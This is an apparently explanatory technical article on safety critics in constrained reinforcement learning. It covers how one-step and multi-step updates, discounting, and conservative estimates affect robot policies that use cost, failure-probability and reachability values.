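# Estimating safety values in constrained reinforcement learning: one-step and multi-step updates, cautious policies, and actions missing from the data

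## What does a safety critic estimate, and how does a policy use it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the *state* $s$ of its environment (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and picks an *action* $a$. It then receives a number, the *reward* $r$, which measures how well the task is going, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy* $\pi$. In most modern work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

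A designer can give a collision a reward of −100, but Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent may still collide if it expects to gain more than 100 elsewhere. Safe reinforcement learning therefore records a *cost* $c$ separately from reward. The cost is zero on harmless steps and positive when the agent does damage or breaks a rule.

Both numbers matter over time, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives a signal $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. A *value function* is the expected discounted sum from a given starting point when the agent follows $\pi$. For cost, starting from a state and an action, it is

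$$Q_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\textstyle\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The total from now on is the cost of this step plus the discounted total from the next step on. That observation, written as an equation, is the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s',a')\big].$$

The one-step update lets a program learn long-run values from single observed steps, though how well those values reflect danger many steps ahead is a separate question.

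The standard formal problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward, a cost, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward of a whole run under $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected discounted cost, and $d$ for the limit. The task, as Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write it, is

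$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this form to its similarity to the reward objective, which allows the same methods to learn both. However, the limit applies only to the average cost. With $d=1$, a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in one run out of ten and zero in the rest satisfies the constraint. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) objects that allowing a positive average cost makes little sense for something like a collision, and that the limit takes a lot of tuning.

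### Three quantities under one name

Many algorithms train an *actor* network, which is the policy, alongside a *critic* network, which learns a value function. A *safety critic* is a critic that predicts future danger. Researchers use the term for at least three different predictions.

**Discounted total cost** is the function $Q_C$ above. It counts every violation, so touching a wall ten times adds about ten times as much cost as touching it once.

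**The probability of ever failing** needs only an indicator $I(s)$, equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic on such labels (the robot fell, the hand dropped the cube) with the equation

$$Q_F(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_F(s',a')\big].$$

The factor $1-I(s)$ stops the count at the first failure, so the true value never exceeds 1. If episodes end on a violation and $\gamma=1$, the value is exactly the probability of a violation, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues note in *Recovery RL* (2020). With $\gamma<1$, the value no longer equals that probability, because later failures are discounted. At $\gamma=0.9$, a certain failure 16 steps away scores $0.9^{16}\approx 0.185$ and would pass a limit of 0.2. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for testing safe driving methods, lets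 episodes continue after a violation but keeps the same equation, because the cap on its values helps keep estimates from growing out of control.

**The worst-moment safety value** comes from control theory, where engineers study it as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It needs a graded danger signal $\ell(s)$, positive during a violation and negative otherwise; the distance to the nearest obstacle with a minus sign in front would do for the safe side. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, define the value of a state as the highest signal from now on:

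$$V(s_t)=\sup_{k\ge t}\ell(s_k),\qquad V(s)=\max\{\ell(s),\,V(s')\}.$$

A safety value above zero means that a violation is coming, while a negative value gives the margin at the point where the agent comes closest to one. The safety value of an action assumes that the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. For example, *CrossSafe* (2026) also calls its version a safety critic but treats negative values as failure.

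### The same two actions, ranked three ways

Suppose a warehouse robot stands 2 cm short of a line it must not cross. The danger signal is the robot's distance past the line in centimetres, the cost is 1 for every step over the line, and $\gamma=0.9$. One action, "skim", takes the robot 1 cm over the line for three steps. The other, "cut", takes it 5 cm over for one step.

| | Skim | Cut |
|---|---|---|
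| Danger signal, steps 0 to 3 | −2, 1, 1, 1 | −2, −1, 5, −1 |
| Cost, steps 0 to 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Discounted total cost | 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439 | 0.81 |
| Probability of ever failing | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-moment safety value | 1 | 5 |

Cutting is three times safer than skimming when measured by total cost, but skimming is safer when measured by the worst moment. The failure probability is the same for both. Discounting would make cutting look safer, at 0.81 against 0.9, only because its failure comes a step later.

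In a random version of this example, skimming goes wrong as in the table with probability 0.2 and cutting with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the robot comes no closer to the line than 1 cm. The expected discounted cost is now 0.488 for skimming and 0.405 for cutting, so cutting is still better by that measure, even though skimming is less likely to fail.

Averaged over outcomes, skimming has a worst-moment value of $0.2\cdot 1+0.8\cdot(-1)=-0.6$. A negative value should mean that no violation will happen, yet one run in five crosses the line. Ganai and colleagues define the worst-moment value only where the environment and policy are both deterministic, and use a failure probability where they are not. They also object that the worst-moment value gives a weak learning signal. Skimming for thirty steps scores the same as skimming for three, so a policy gets no credit for reducing the lesser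 violations.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitable cost limit implies a limit on the failure probability. The expected number of unsafe steps is at least the probability of one or more unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number under $\delta$ also keeps the probability under $\delta$. (With discounting, the guarantee loosens by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is the length of the run.) A limit on the failure probability doesn't imply the same limit on the expected number. Skimming, for example, has a failure probability of 0.2 but an expected 0.6 unsafe steps, so it satisfies a limit of 0.3 on the probability but not on the expected number.

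A critic's estimate also depends on the policy the agent follows after the action. A state can look dangerous under a poor policy even if a better one could stay safe from there. In the notation of Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, the states from which a given policy stays safe are a subset of the *viable set*, the states from which some policy could stay safe. Srinivasan and colleagues encountered this dependence in practice. If the critic learns from all of the agent's past behaviour, including its reckless early behaviour, even a careful action looks dangerous because reckless actions followed it in the data. They therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of policies that the critic was already restraining.

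### A price on danger

The commonest use of a safety critic is as a penalty. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with a price $\nu\ge 0$ on cost:

$$\min_{\nu\ge 0}\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\nu\,(J_C(\pi)-d).$$

As described in *SGPC* (2026), the algorithm trains a reward critic $Q_R$ and a cost critic $Q_C$, then alternates between two updates. The first shifts the actor towards actions with a low value of $-Q_R+\nu Q_C$. The second raises the multiplier $\nu$ when the cost $J_C$ exceeds the limit $d$ and lowers it when the cost is below the limit: $\nu\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \nu+\eta\,(J_C-d)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Bista describes $\nu$ as a learned penalty for violation, and warns that it can react too slowly, so that the policy breaks the limit, or too sharply, so that the policy becomes overcautious even with an accurate critic.

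If the critic underestimates the danger of an unsafe action, the actor is more likely to choose it, because the actor is trained to favor actions that the critic rates as safe. Gao and colleagues argue that this is how unsafe actions with high reward get chosen. If the critic overestimates the danger of a safe action, the actor tends to avoid it and loses whatever reward it would have brought.

Adding the same constant to every value of $Q_C$ doesn't change which action minimises $-Q_R+\nu Q_C$, so a uniform error doesn't directly affect the actor. It may still affect the multiplier $\nu$ if the algorithm computes $J_C$ from the critic, as Srinivasan and colleagues in effect do with their failure critic. In that case, with a limit of 25, a cost estimate that is 10 too high pushes the policy down to a true cost of 15, while one that is 10 too low lets it settle at 35. If the estimate is more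 than 25 too high, every policy's estimated cost exceeds the limit, and the multiplier rises until it reaches whatever cap the programmer set.

Other implementations avoid this by updating the multiplier from measured episode costs. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a baseline that does so, which makes a constant error in the critic harmless, but uneven errors still matter. In one run of that baseline, the critic had no floor at zero, so the actor could keep lowering the predicted cost. The critic's estimate fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and the run's return collapsed.

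### A threshold that blocks actions

A policy can also use the critic to filter actions. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned zero probability to any action with $Q_F(s,a)$ above a limit $\varepsilon$ and rescaled the other probabilities. For continuous actions, their program draws a batch of candidates from the policy, discards those above the limit, and samples from the rest. If every candidate is above the limit, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same fallback.

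The limit changes how the agent behaves. In one of their tests, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal past two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge between them or by a long way round. It went round when the limit was $\varepsilon=0.05$ and took the bridge when it was $\varepsilon=0.2$. The detour is cautious in the everyday sense, but if the bridge really carried more than a 5% risk, the agent was only obeying its limit.

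A filter depends on the absolute size of the estimate, not only on how it ranks the actions. It lets dangerous actions through when estimates are too low and blocks safe ones when they are too high. If estimates are so high that it blocks everything, the agent has only its fallback actions left. For the walking robot and the robot hand in these experiments, those actions typically steadied the machine and collected little reward for the rest of the episode. On the hand's cube-turning task, the filtered policy dropped the cube less often than an unconstrained one but performed worse, and the paper calls it overly cautious there.

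High estimates can also stall learning early in training. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) tested a planner that keeps only imagined trajectories whose predicted cost falls below a fixed threshold. The untrained policy was unsafe, so predicted costs started high, few trajectories passed, and performance improved only once the estimates had dropped below the threshold. The early estimates may well have been right about the policy at the time, but they were a poor guide to what a better policy could do from the same states. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, because violations then rose steeply.

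### A trigger for a backup policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues use two policies. A task policy, trained only to maximise reward, proposes an action. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is above $\varepsilon$, a recovery policy chooses an action instead. The recovery policy is trained to minimise the same critic's risk estimate.

If the critic overestimates risk, the recovery policy takes over when nothing is wrong, and the agent makes no progress on its task. Underestimating risk makes the recovery policy take over late, perhaps in a state from which no policy can recover. If the critic ranks actions in the wrong order, the recovery policy also chooses the wrong actions. A constant error doesn't change which actions the recovery policy chooses, only how often it takes over.

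*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) found that a safety layer relying on an inaccurate model of the robot intervened too readily under some mismatches, and too late to catch an imminent failure when the mismatch changed sign. The threshold for intervening can also be set so that the fallback policy takes every step, as in a baseline from *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026). Even with a good trigger, a task policy that doesn't account for safety can keep moving toward the safety boundary while the filter keeps correcting it, which produces motion that Rao and colleagues describe as erratic and jittery.

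### Cautious estimates and cautious policies

A *conservative estimate* tends to overstate danger. A *conservative policy* gives up reward to avoid actions that are safe enough. A conservative estimate doesn't necessarily produce a conservative policy. For example, a robot might have three options, where "danger" is the probability of failing.

| | Wait | Side route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
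| Reward | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| True danger | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Estimate, raised evenly by 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Estimate, raised unevenly | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Suppose the policy penalizes each option by a fixed 10 times the critic's estimate. With the true values, the options score 0.8, 2.2 and 2.0, so the robot takes the side route. Raising every estimate by 0.10 makes the critic conservative, but it lowers every score by 1, to −0.2, 1.2 and 1.0, so the robot still takes the side route.

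The same critic can be used as a filter with a risk limit of 0.15. With the true values, waiting and the side route both pass, and the robot takes the side route. With the raised values, only waiting passes, so the robot gives up two units of reward to avoid an action whose true risk, 0.08, is well within the limit. A backup policy with the same limit would take over at the same point.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) observed that if all reward value estimates are too high by the same amount, the preferences between actions don't change and the policy need not get worse. *ADDQ* (2025) repeats this point. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver also said that real errors differ across states and actions, and that these differences cause the harm.

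In the last row of the table, a conservative critic makes the policy less cautious. Every estimate in that row is at or above the true value, but the critic overestimates the risk of the two safer options far more than that of the dangerous one. With a penalty weight of 10, the scores are −1.2, 0.2 and 1.9, so the robot takes the shortcut, which has a 30% chance of failure.

Deliberate pessimism rarely raises cost estimates by the same amount for every action. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses their highest prediction when choosing actions. This raises the estimate most where the critics disagree, often at actions the data hardly covers. Its shield was more conservative on a simulated running robot, the environment where its prediction errors were largest.

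## How does a one-step update learn about danger many steps ahead?

In one step, the agent observes the danger signal at its current state and the state it reaches next. A one-step update combines that signal with the critic's own prediction for the next state to form a learning target. Using the critic's prediction this way is called bootstrapping. A distant failure can therefore affect the prediction for an early state only through the predictions for all the states in between.

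Srinivasan and colleagues trained their failure critic this way in 2020, in an algorithm they named SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The target is the right-hand side of their failure equation, with one observed next state $s'$ and one next action $a'$ in place of the average:

$$y = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\bar Q_F(s',a').$$

Training moves the network's prediction for $(s,a)$ towards $y$ by reducing the squared difference between them. The bar marks a delayed copy of the critic, which changes more slowly and so keeps the target from shifting at every update.

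The corresponding target for the worst-moment value is a year older. Engineers used to compute that value on a grid laid over all possible states, and Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of such methods at about five continuous state variables. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, learned the value from samples instead. They checked their results against analytic and numerical solutions, then went up to simulated systems with 18 state dimensions. With positive values for danger, their target is

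$$y = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\max\{\ell(s),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\}.$$

Taking the minimum means assuming that the agent will choose the safest available action next, so this critic estimates danger under the safest policy rather than the current one. To evaluate a particular policy, one replaces the minimum with the prediction for that policy's next action. Taking the lowest of several noisy predictions also pulls the estimate below the true danger.

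### Why the worst-moment equation needs a discount

The second target includes a discount because of a problem with the update. The discount isn't needed to keep the value finite, since the worst moment of a trajectory is a maximum, and a maximum over an endless future can't grow without bound the way a sum can.

Suppose a robot circles a loop of harmless states, each with a danger signal of −1, so the true worst-moment value is −1 everywhere on the loop. If an untrained critic predicts 3 for every state, the undiscounted update gives $\max\{-1, 3\}=3$, and the false alarm never goes away. Any constant from −1 upwards satisfies the equation on the loop, so the initial guess determines which one the critic ends up with. The first update corrects a guess that is too low, such as −5, because $\max\{-1,-5\}=-1$.

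A *contraction* is an update that shrinks the gap between any two value functions by at least a fixed factor, and the undiscounted update fails this test. Two critics that predict 3 and 4 around the loop remain exactly 1 apart. With the discount, the term $(1-\gamma)\ell(s)$ is the same for both critics, taking the maximum with the same $\ell(s)$ can't widen the gap between them, and the factor $\gamma$ narrows it. Writing $T$ for the discounted update,

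$$\max_s|TV_1(s)-TV_2(s)|\ \le\ \gamma\,\max_s|V_1(s)-V_2(s)|.$$

Repeated updates therefore converge to a single fixed point whatever the initial guess. At $\gamma=0.9$, the false value of 3 becomes $0.1\cdot(-1)+0.9\cdot 3=2.6$, then 2.24, and converges to −1. Hsu and colleagues call the contraction a crucial requirement for Q-learning to converge, though the convergence proof covers tables with one entry per state and action, not neural networks. The undiscounted failure-probability equation also has many solutions on a loop without failures, since any constant between 0 and 1 satisfies it.

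Other discounted equations serve the same purpose. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, obtain a unique fixed point from a related control problem. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes another version with a tighter contraction, which lets learning converge faster. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the discounted equation from a running cost that adds up over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2019 approach is still in use. Rao and colleagues restate it with an adversarial disturbance added, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies a discounted reachability update to cars.

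All these methods recover the true worst-moment value, or something close to it, only in a limit. At any $\gamma$ below 1, the fixed point of the 2019 equation differs from the true value. Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends at the current step, and only the present signal counts. A critic trained this way therefore gives less weight to failures further in the future.

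### A corridor with a certain failure at the end

Suppose an agent at the mouth of a corridor can still turn back. Once it is inside, every action moves it one cell forward, and the last cell is a failure. Let $k$ be the number of steps to that cell. The true probability of failure is 1 in every cell. If the danger signal is −1 before the failure and +1 at it, the true worst-moment value is also +1 in every cell.

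If a failure critic starts with the correct value, 1, for the last cell and predicts 0 everywhere else, the first sweep of updates gives $\gamma$ to the cell next to the failure and leaves the earlier cells at 0. The second sweep gives $\gamma^2$ to the cell before that. Nonzero values spread back one cell per sweep, so a cell 20 steps from the failure still has a value of 0 after 19 sweeps. The twentieth sweep raises it to $\gamma^{20}$, and later sweeps don't change it.

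The worst-moment value converges in a similar way. One step before the failure it is $(1-\gamma)(-1)+\gamma\cdot 1 = 2\gamma-1$, and repeating the calculation backwards gives $2\gamma^k-1$ at $k$ steps before the failure.

| Steps to failure | Failure probability, γ = 0.9 | Worst-moment value, γ = 0.9 | Failure probability, γ = 0.99 | Worst-moment value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
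| 6 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −0.76 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 68 | 0.001 | −0.998 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, a filter with a threshold of 0.15 lets the agent enter a 20-step corridor that ends in certain failure, because discounting lowers the estimate at the entrance to 0.12. The estimate first exceeds the threshold 18 steps before the failure, when the agent can no longer turn back. The worst-moment critic turns positive only 6 steps before the failure at $\gamma=0.9$, compared with 68 steps at $\gamma=0.99$.

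The two critics give the same information here, since the worst-moment value, $2\gamma^k-1$, is twice the discounted failure probability, $\gamma^k$, minus one. Checking whether the worst-moment value is above zero is therefore the same as checking whether the discounted probability is above 0.5. This threshold is very lax, and because it is built into the equation, the designer may never notice having chosen it.

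The warning distance also depends on how the designer scales the danger signal. If the signal is −1 before the failure and +0.1 at it, the critic's value at $\gamma=0.9$ is −0.01 one step before an inevitable violation, so it gives no warning. If the signal is −0.1 before the failure and +1 at it, the critic warns 22 steps ahead. Without a discount, the signal's magnitudes would not affect the sign of the critic's value.

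### Slow spread, a shifted answer and copied errors

The corridor example combines faults that need different remedies. The slow spread of information is the least serious, because more updates fix it, though it can take many of them. In practice, each update moves a prediction only a fraction of the way to its target. If that fraction is a tenth, a cell 20 steps from the failure needs about 200 sweeps to reach half its final value. A sweep that started at the failure and worked backwards would carry information about the failure through the whole table in one pass, but programs usually draw stored steps in random order.

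Hsu and colleagues may have seen a penalty spread too slowly in an ordinary discounted-sum learner. Their simulated particle moves upward at a constant speed, can steer only sideways, and has to get past two thin obstacles. The learned policies failed to steer around the obstacles from the central region below them. They suggest that the value changes so abruptly at the obstacles that the penalty has difficulty spreading to the region below. Their own method did much better, but it used $\gamma=0.9999$, while the discounted-sum learner used 0.95. At 0.95, a penalty 60 steps away has a weight below 0.05, so part of the failure could equally be due to the discount.

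That effect is a fault of the fixed point, so more training or data won't remove it. A perfect table for the corridor at $\gamma=0.9$ still contains 0.12 where the truth is 1. In a pure safety problem, the error makes distant danger look smaller than it is. Hsu and colleagues found that the error reverses in *reach-avoid* problems, where the agent must get to a target without failing on the way, because an agent that hasn't arrived when the episode stops early counts as unsuccessful. In a harmless corridor with the target at the far end, and signals of +1 before the target and −1 at it, their value $k$ steps from the target is $1-2\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this value wrongly marks the target as out of reach from 7 or more steps away. They prove that, at every $\gamma$, the agent can succeed from every state with a favourable value. The safety-only equation of 2019 has no such guarantee.

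The remaining problem is that one-step updates copy the critic's own errors. Suppose that at $\gamma=0.99$ a neural network mistakes the cell 5 steps from failure for a harmless one and predicts 0.30 instead of 0.95. The target is then 0.297 for the cell before it and 0.294 for the one before that, and the cell 20 steps from failure ends up at 0.26 instead of 0.82. This can happen even if the agent has walked the whole corridor and failed at the end many times, because a one-step target for an early cell doesn't use that outcome. A target built from enough observed steps would include the failure itself.

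The reach-avoid theorem helps separate this fault from the previous one, because it shows that discounting alone can't make that critic predict success from a state where success is impossible. Yet the trained networks predicted success from many states where the learned policy then failed. The false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a chase between two cars. These figures include all network errors, whether copied or not. They also depend on the learned policy, and a better policy might have succeeded from some of those states.

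For the simple car, Hsu and colleagues ran the learned policy forward in a simulator to see whether it succeeded, instead of relying on the predicted value. If the simulator is accurate, this eliminates false successes by construction. But it gives up the main advantage of a critic, which estimates safety without running the policy.

### Raising the discount during training

The distortion vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but raising $\gamma$ has a drawback, as the loop of harmless states shows. The critic there started at 3 when the true value was −1, an error of 4, and the false alarm clears once the error falls below 1.

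| γ | Steps of warning in the corridor | Sweeps to clear the false alarm on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 138 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 1,386 |

Each tenfold gain in warning distance makes false alarms last about ten times longer. Copied errors also spread further. At $\gamma=0.9$, about 21% of an error in one cell remains 15 cells upstream, while at $\gamma=0.99$ about 86% remains.

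The usual compromise is to start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it during training, so that the critic corrects its worst initial errors while the contraction is strong and approaches the true value later. When Hsu and colleagues did this with a table, the approved region at first barely extended beyond the target, then grew towards the exact reach-avoid set. Their neural networks behaved the same way, with some errors near the boundary, but they say this depends on raising $\gamma$ slowly. Each increase moves the fixed point, so the critic has to learn a new value just as its updates become less effective at correcting errors.

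For humanoid robots, Chen and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 in the one-step method they used as a baseline. Even the final value gives only 68 steps of warning for a signal that jumps from −1 to +1, or 1.4 seconds for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. A signal that climbs gradually as an obstacle approaches would give more. They object that $\gamma$ controls both stability and accuracy in the one-step equation. Their multi-step method has a separate parameter for each.

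### How SQRL's discount was chosen

Srinivasan and colleagues instead used a very low discount. They chose $\gamma=0.7$, or $0.65$ for the lava-pit task, and a risk threshold of $\varepsilon=0.1$ by cross-validation, trying several settings and keeping the one that did best. They tuned both numbers during pre-training, where failures were tolerable, because tuning them on the final task would itself have been unsafe.

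At $\gamma=0.7$, a failure that is certain to happen 6 steps later scores 0.118, but one 7 steps later scores 0.082, which is low enough to pass the safety check. Episodes were much longer than this, at up to 500 steps for the walking robot and 100 for the robot hand. The short range was deliberate, since the paper introduces the discount as a limit on how far back the failure signal spreads. The critic was still useful. While learning to walk faster, the robot fell about 5% of the time, and an unconstrained learner fell about three times as often. Six steps of warning may well be enough if the robot can regain its balance in that time.

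The paper's safety proof in effect assumes this, because it requires every safe state to have some action that can lead to another safe state. That requirement rules out the corridor, where the cell before the failure has no such action. The proof keeps the discounted probability below $\varepsilon$.

Such low discounts may have done well in tuning because they correct early pessimism faster, although the paper doesn't test this. At the start of training, the critic predicted that most actions would fail. If it predicts a risk of 0.5 everywhere in a harmless region, one-step updates bring the estimate below 0.1 after 5 sweeps at $\gamma=0.7$, but only after 161 at $\gamma=0.99$. Until the estimate falls below 0.1, the filter rejects every action in that region.

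Srinivasan and colleagues also countered the pessimism by taking the next action in the learning target from the unfiltered policy. In theory, their critic estimates the risk of the filtered policy, but the early critic would have rejected most of the safe actions. Using the unfiltered policy tends to raise the converged estimates, since it includes risky actions that the filter would have blocked, while the low discount lowers the estimates. They tuned the final threshold with both effects present, so its value of 0.1 is hard to interpret as a 10% probability of any particular event.

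The ablations, which change one design choice at a time, cover the threshold and the critic's data. Pre-training was more stable with the safety critic than without it, at thresholds of both 0.05 and 0.15. Updating the critic's data with new runs from the latest policy made the walking robot's failure rate steadier during pre-training. It also led to significantly higher reward on the faster gait afterwards, which the paper attributes to a less pessimistic critic. None of the reported ablations varied the discount.

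That gap affects how to interpret the lava-pit test, in which a looser threshold sent the agent over the bridge. Srinivasan and colleagues say the threshold controls how much risk the agent accepts. With the discount of 0.65 listed for that task, it also controls how far ahead the filter reacts. When failure is certain, its discounted value exceeds the stricter threshold, 0.05, from 6 steps away, but exceeds the looser one, 0.2, only from 3. The agent may have crossed the bridge because it tolerated more risk or because the filter reacted later, and the test result is consistent with either explanation.

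### From safety values to trained policies

Fisac and colleagues sought the safest policy, and Hsu and colleagues sought one that reaches a target safely. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a policy to maximise reward, with the worst-moment value as a constraint. The policy must satisfy $V(s)\le 0$ at every starting state from which safety is possible, not just on average.

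Each state has its own constraint and so needs its own multiplier, which a neural network represents as a function $\nu(s)$. The safety critic learns from the discounted one-step target of 2019, but with the current policy's next action in place of the minimum. The actor then minimises $-Q_R+\nu(s)\,Q_h$, where $Q_h$ is the worst-moment value of an action. If a state lies outside the viable set, no policy can bring its safety value down to zero, so $\nu(s)$ rises until it hits a cap. If the cap is high, reward has little effect in that state, and the actor essentially minimises the worst violation.

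The learned safe region closely matched the numerical solution on a two-variable system. Yu and colleagues then had a simulated drone follow a circle that extended beyond its allowed altitudes. Over five runs, their method learned to track the circle closely within those altitudes, without violations. A method using a control barrier function, a hand-designed condition on how fast the agent may approach the limit, also avoided violations, but by flying the drone back and forth horizontally. The penalty-based methods earned higher returns but broke the altitude limit.

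Yu and colleagues define the safe region with the undiscounted value but train on the discounted one, so a state can satisfy the constraint even when it leads to a violation, if that violation is too many steps away to have much effect on the discounted value. This probably matters little for the drone, which crosses the line within moments if it is close and moving outwards. A corridor-like task would be a harder test. Yu and colleagues also report more violations early in training, which they attribute to the policy exploring the edge of the safe region rather than staying well inside it.

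Ganai and colleagues' RESPO (reachability estimation for safe policy optimization, 2023) also learns a failure probability. Its one-step target is $\max\{I(s),\gamma\,p(s')\}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of ever failing under the current policy. For values between 0 and 1, this equals the SQRL target. RESPO uses the estimate to weight two training objectives rather than to block actions. The first, with weight $1-p(s)$, is to maximize reward with a penalty on total cost. The second, with weight $p(s)$, is only to reduce total cost, so that an agent already headed for a violation limits the damage and returns to safety if it can.

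Underestimating the danger therefore shifts weight toward the objective that includes reward gradually rather than all at once. Twenty steps before an inevitable failure, a discount of 0.9 would leave 88% of the weight on that objective, and a discount of 0.99 would leave 18%. That objective's cost penalty still applies in both cases, but it depends on a cost critic that also learns from discounted one-step targets.

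## How do multi-step updates work when the limit is on total cost?

A one-step target contains one observed cost, and the critic's own prediction supplies the rest. A multi-step target uses more of what actually happened. For discounted total cost, the *n-step target* adds up $n$ observed costs before it turns to the critic:

$$y_t^{(n)} = c_t+\gamma c_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}c_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n Q_C(s_{t+n},a').$$

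The program draws the action $a'$ from the current policy. With $n=1$ this is the one-step target. If $n$ reaches the end of the run, the critic's term disappears and the result is a Monte Carlo target. The formula sums costs over time, so the worst-moment value needs a different formula.

If the critic's prediction at $s_{t+n}$ is off by $e$, the target is off by $\gamma^n e$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a ten-step target still keeps 90% of the error, so the improvement from a single update is modest. Multi-step targets help more over many rounds of training, because each round fits the network to targets that contain its earlier errors and adds a new error. If every round adds the same error $\epsilon$ everywhere, the total settles where $e=\epsilon+\gamma^n e$, which gives $e=\epsilon/(1-\gamma^n)$. With $\epsilon=-0.01$, the critic ends up 1.0 too low with one-step targets, 0.10 too low with ten-step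 targets and 0.016 too low with hundred-step targets. The total error is typically smaller than this, because errors of mixed sign partly cancel.

### What a rare cost does to the target

Longer targets are noisier, and the noise is worst when costs are rare and large. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision at every step, independently of the other steps, and each collision costs 10. At $\gamma=0.99$ the true value is 1, but the critic predicts 0.5 everywhere.

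| Observed steps, n | Average error of the target | Standard deviation | Targets with no collision | Value of those targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.495 | 0.32 | 99.9% | 0.495 |
| 10 | −0.452 | 0.96 | 99.0% | 0.452 |
| 100 | −0.183 | 2.09 | 90.5% | 0.183 |
| 500 | −0.003 | 2.24 | 60.6% | 0.003 |

If one step's cost has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of $n$ observed costs is $\sigma^2(1-\gamma^{2n})/(1-\gamma^2)$. Without discounting, it would grow in proportion to $n$.

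In this example, nine out of ten hundred-step targets equal 0.183, which is below the critic's prediction, itself already too low. The remaining targets include a collision and are at least 3.9, almost four times the true value. Training on a few long runs without a collision therefore lowers the predicted cost further, making the robot appear even safer, and a single collision then raises the prediction sharply.

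Averaging over independent runs reduces the noise but does not change the average error. For a single update in this example, the one-step target has the lower mean squared error with up to about 20 runs, and the hundred-step target does with more than that. The right $n$ therefore depends on how much data the program has and how wrong the critic is, both of which change during training.

### Averaging over all horizons

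The usual way to avoid choosing $n$ is to average the targets of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step:

$$y_t^{\lambda}=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n\ge1}\lambda^{n-1}y_t^{(n)}.$$

A program doesn't need to compute each target separately. It starts at the end of the run and works backwards with

$$y_t^{\lambda}=c_t+\gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q_C(s_{t+1},a')+\lambda\,y_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big].$$

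Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the one-step target and $\lambda=1$ gives the Monte Carlo target. For values in between, the average number of observed steps is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or about 33 at $\lambda=0.97$. This method is called TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference.

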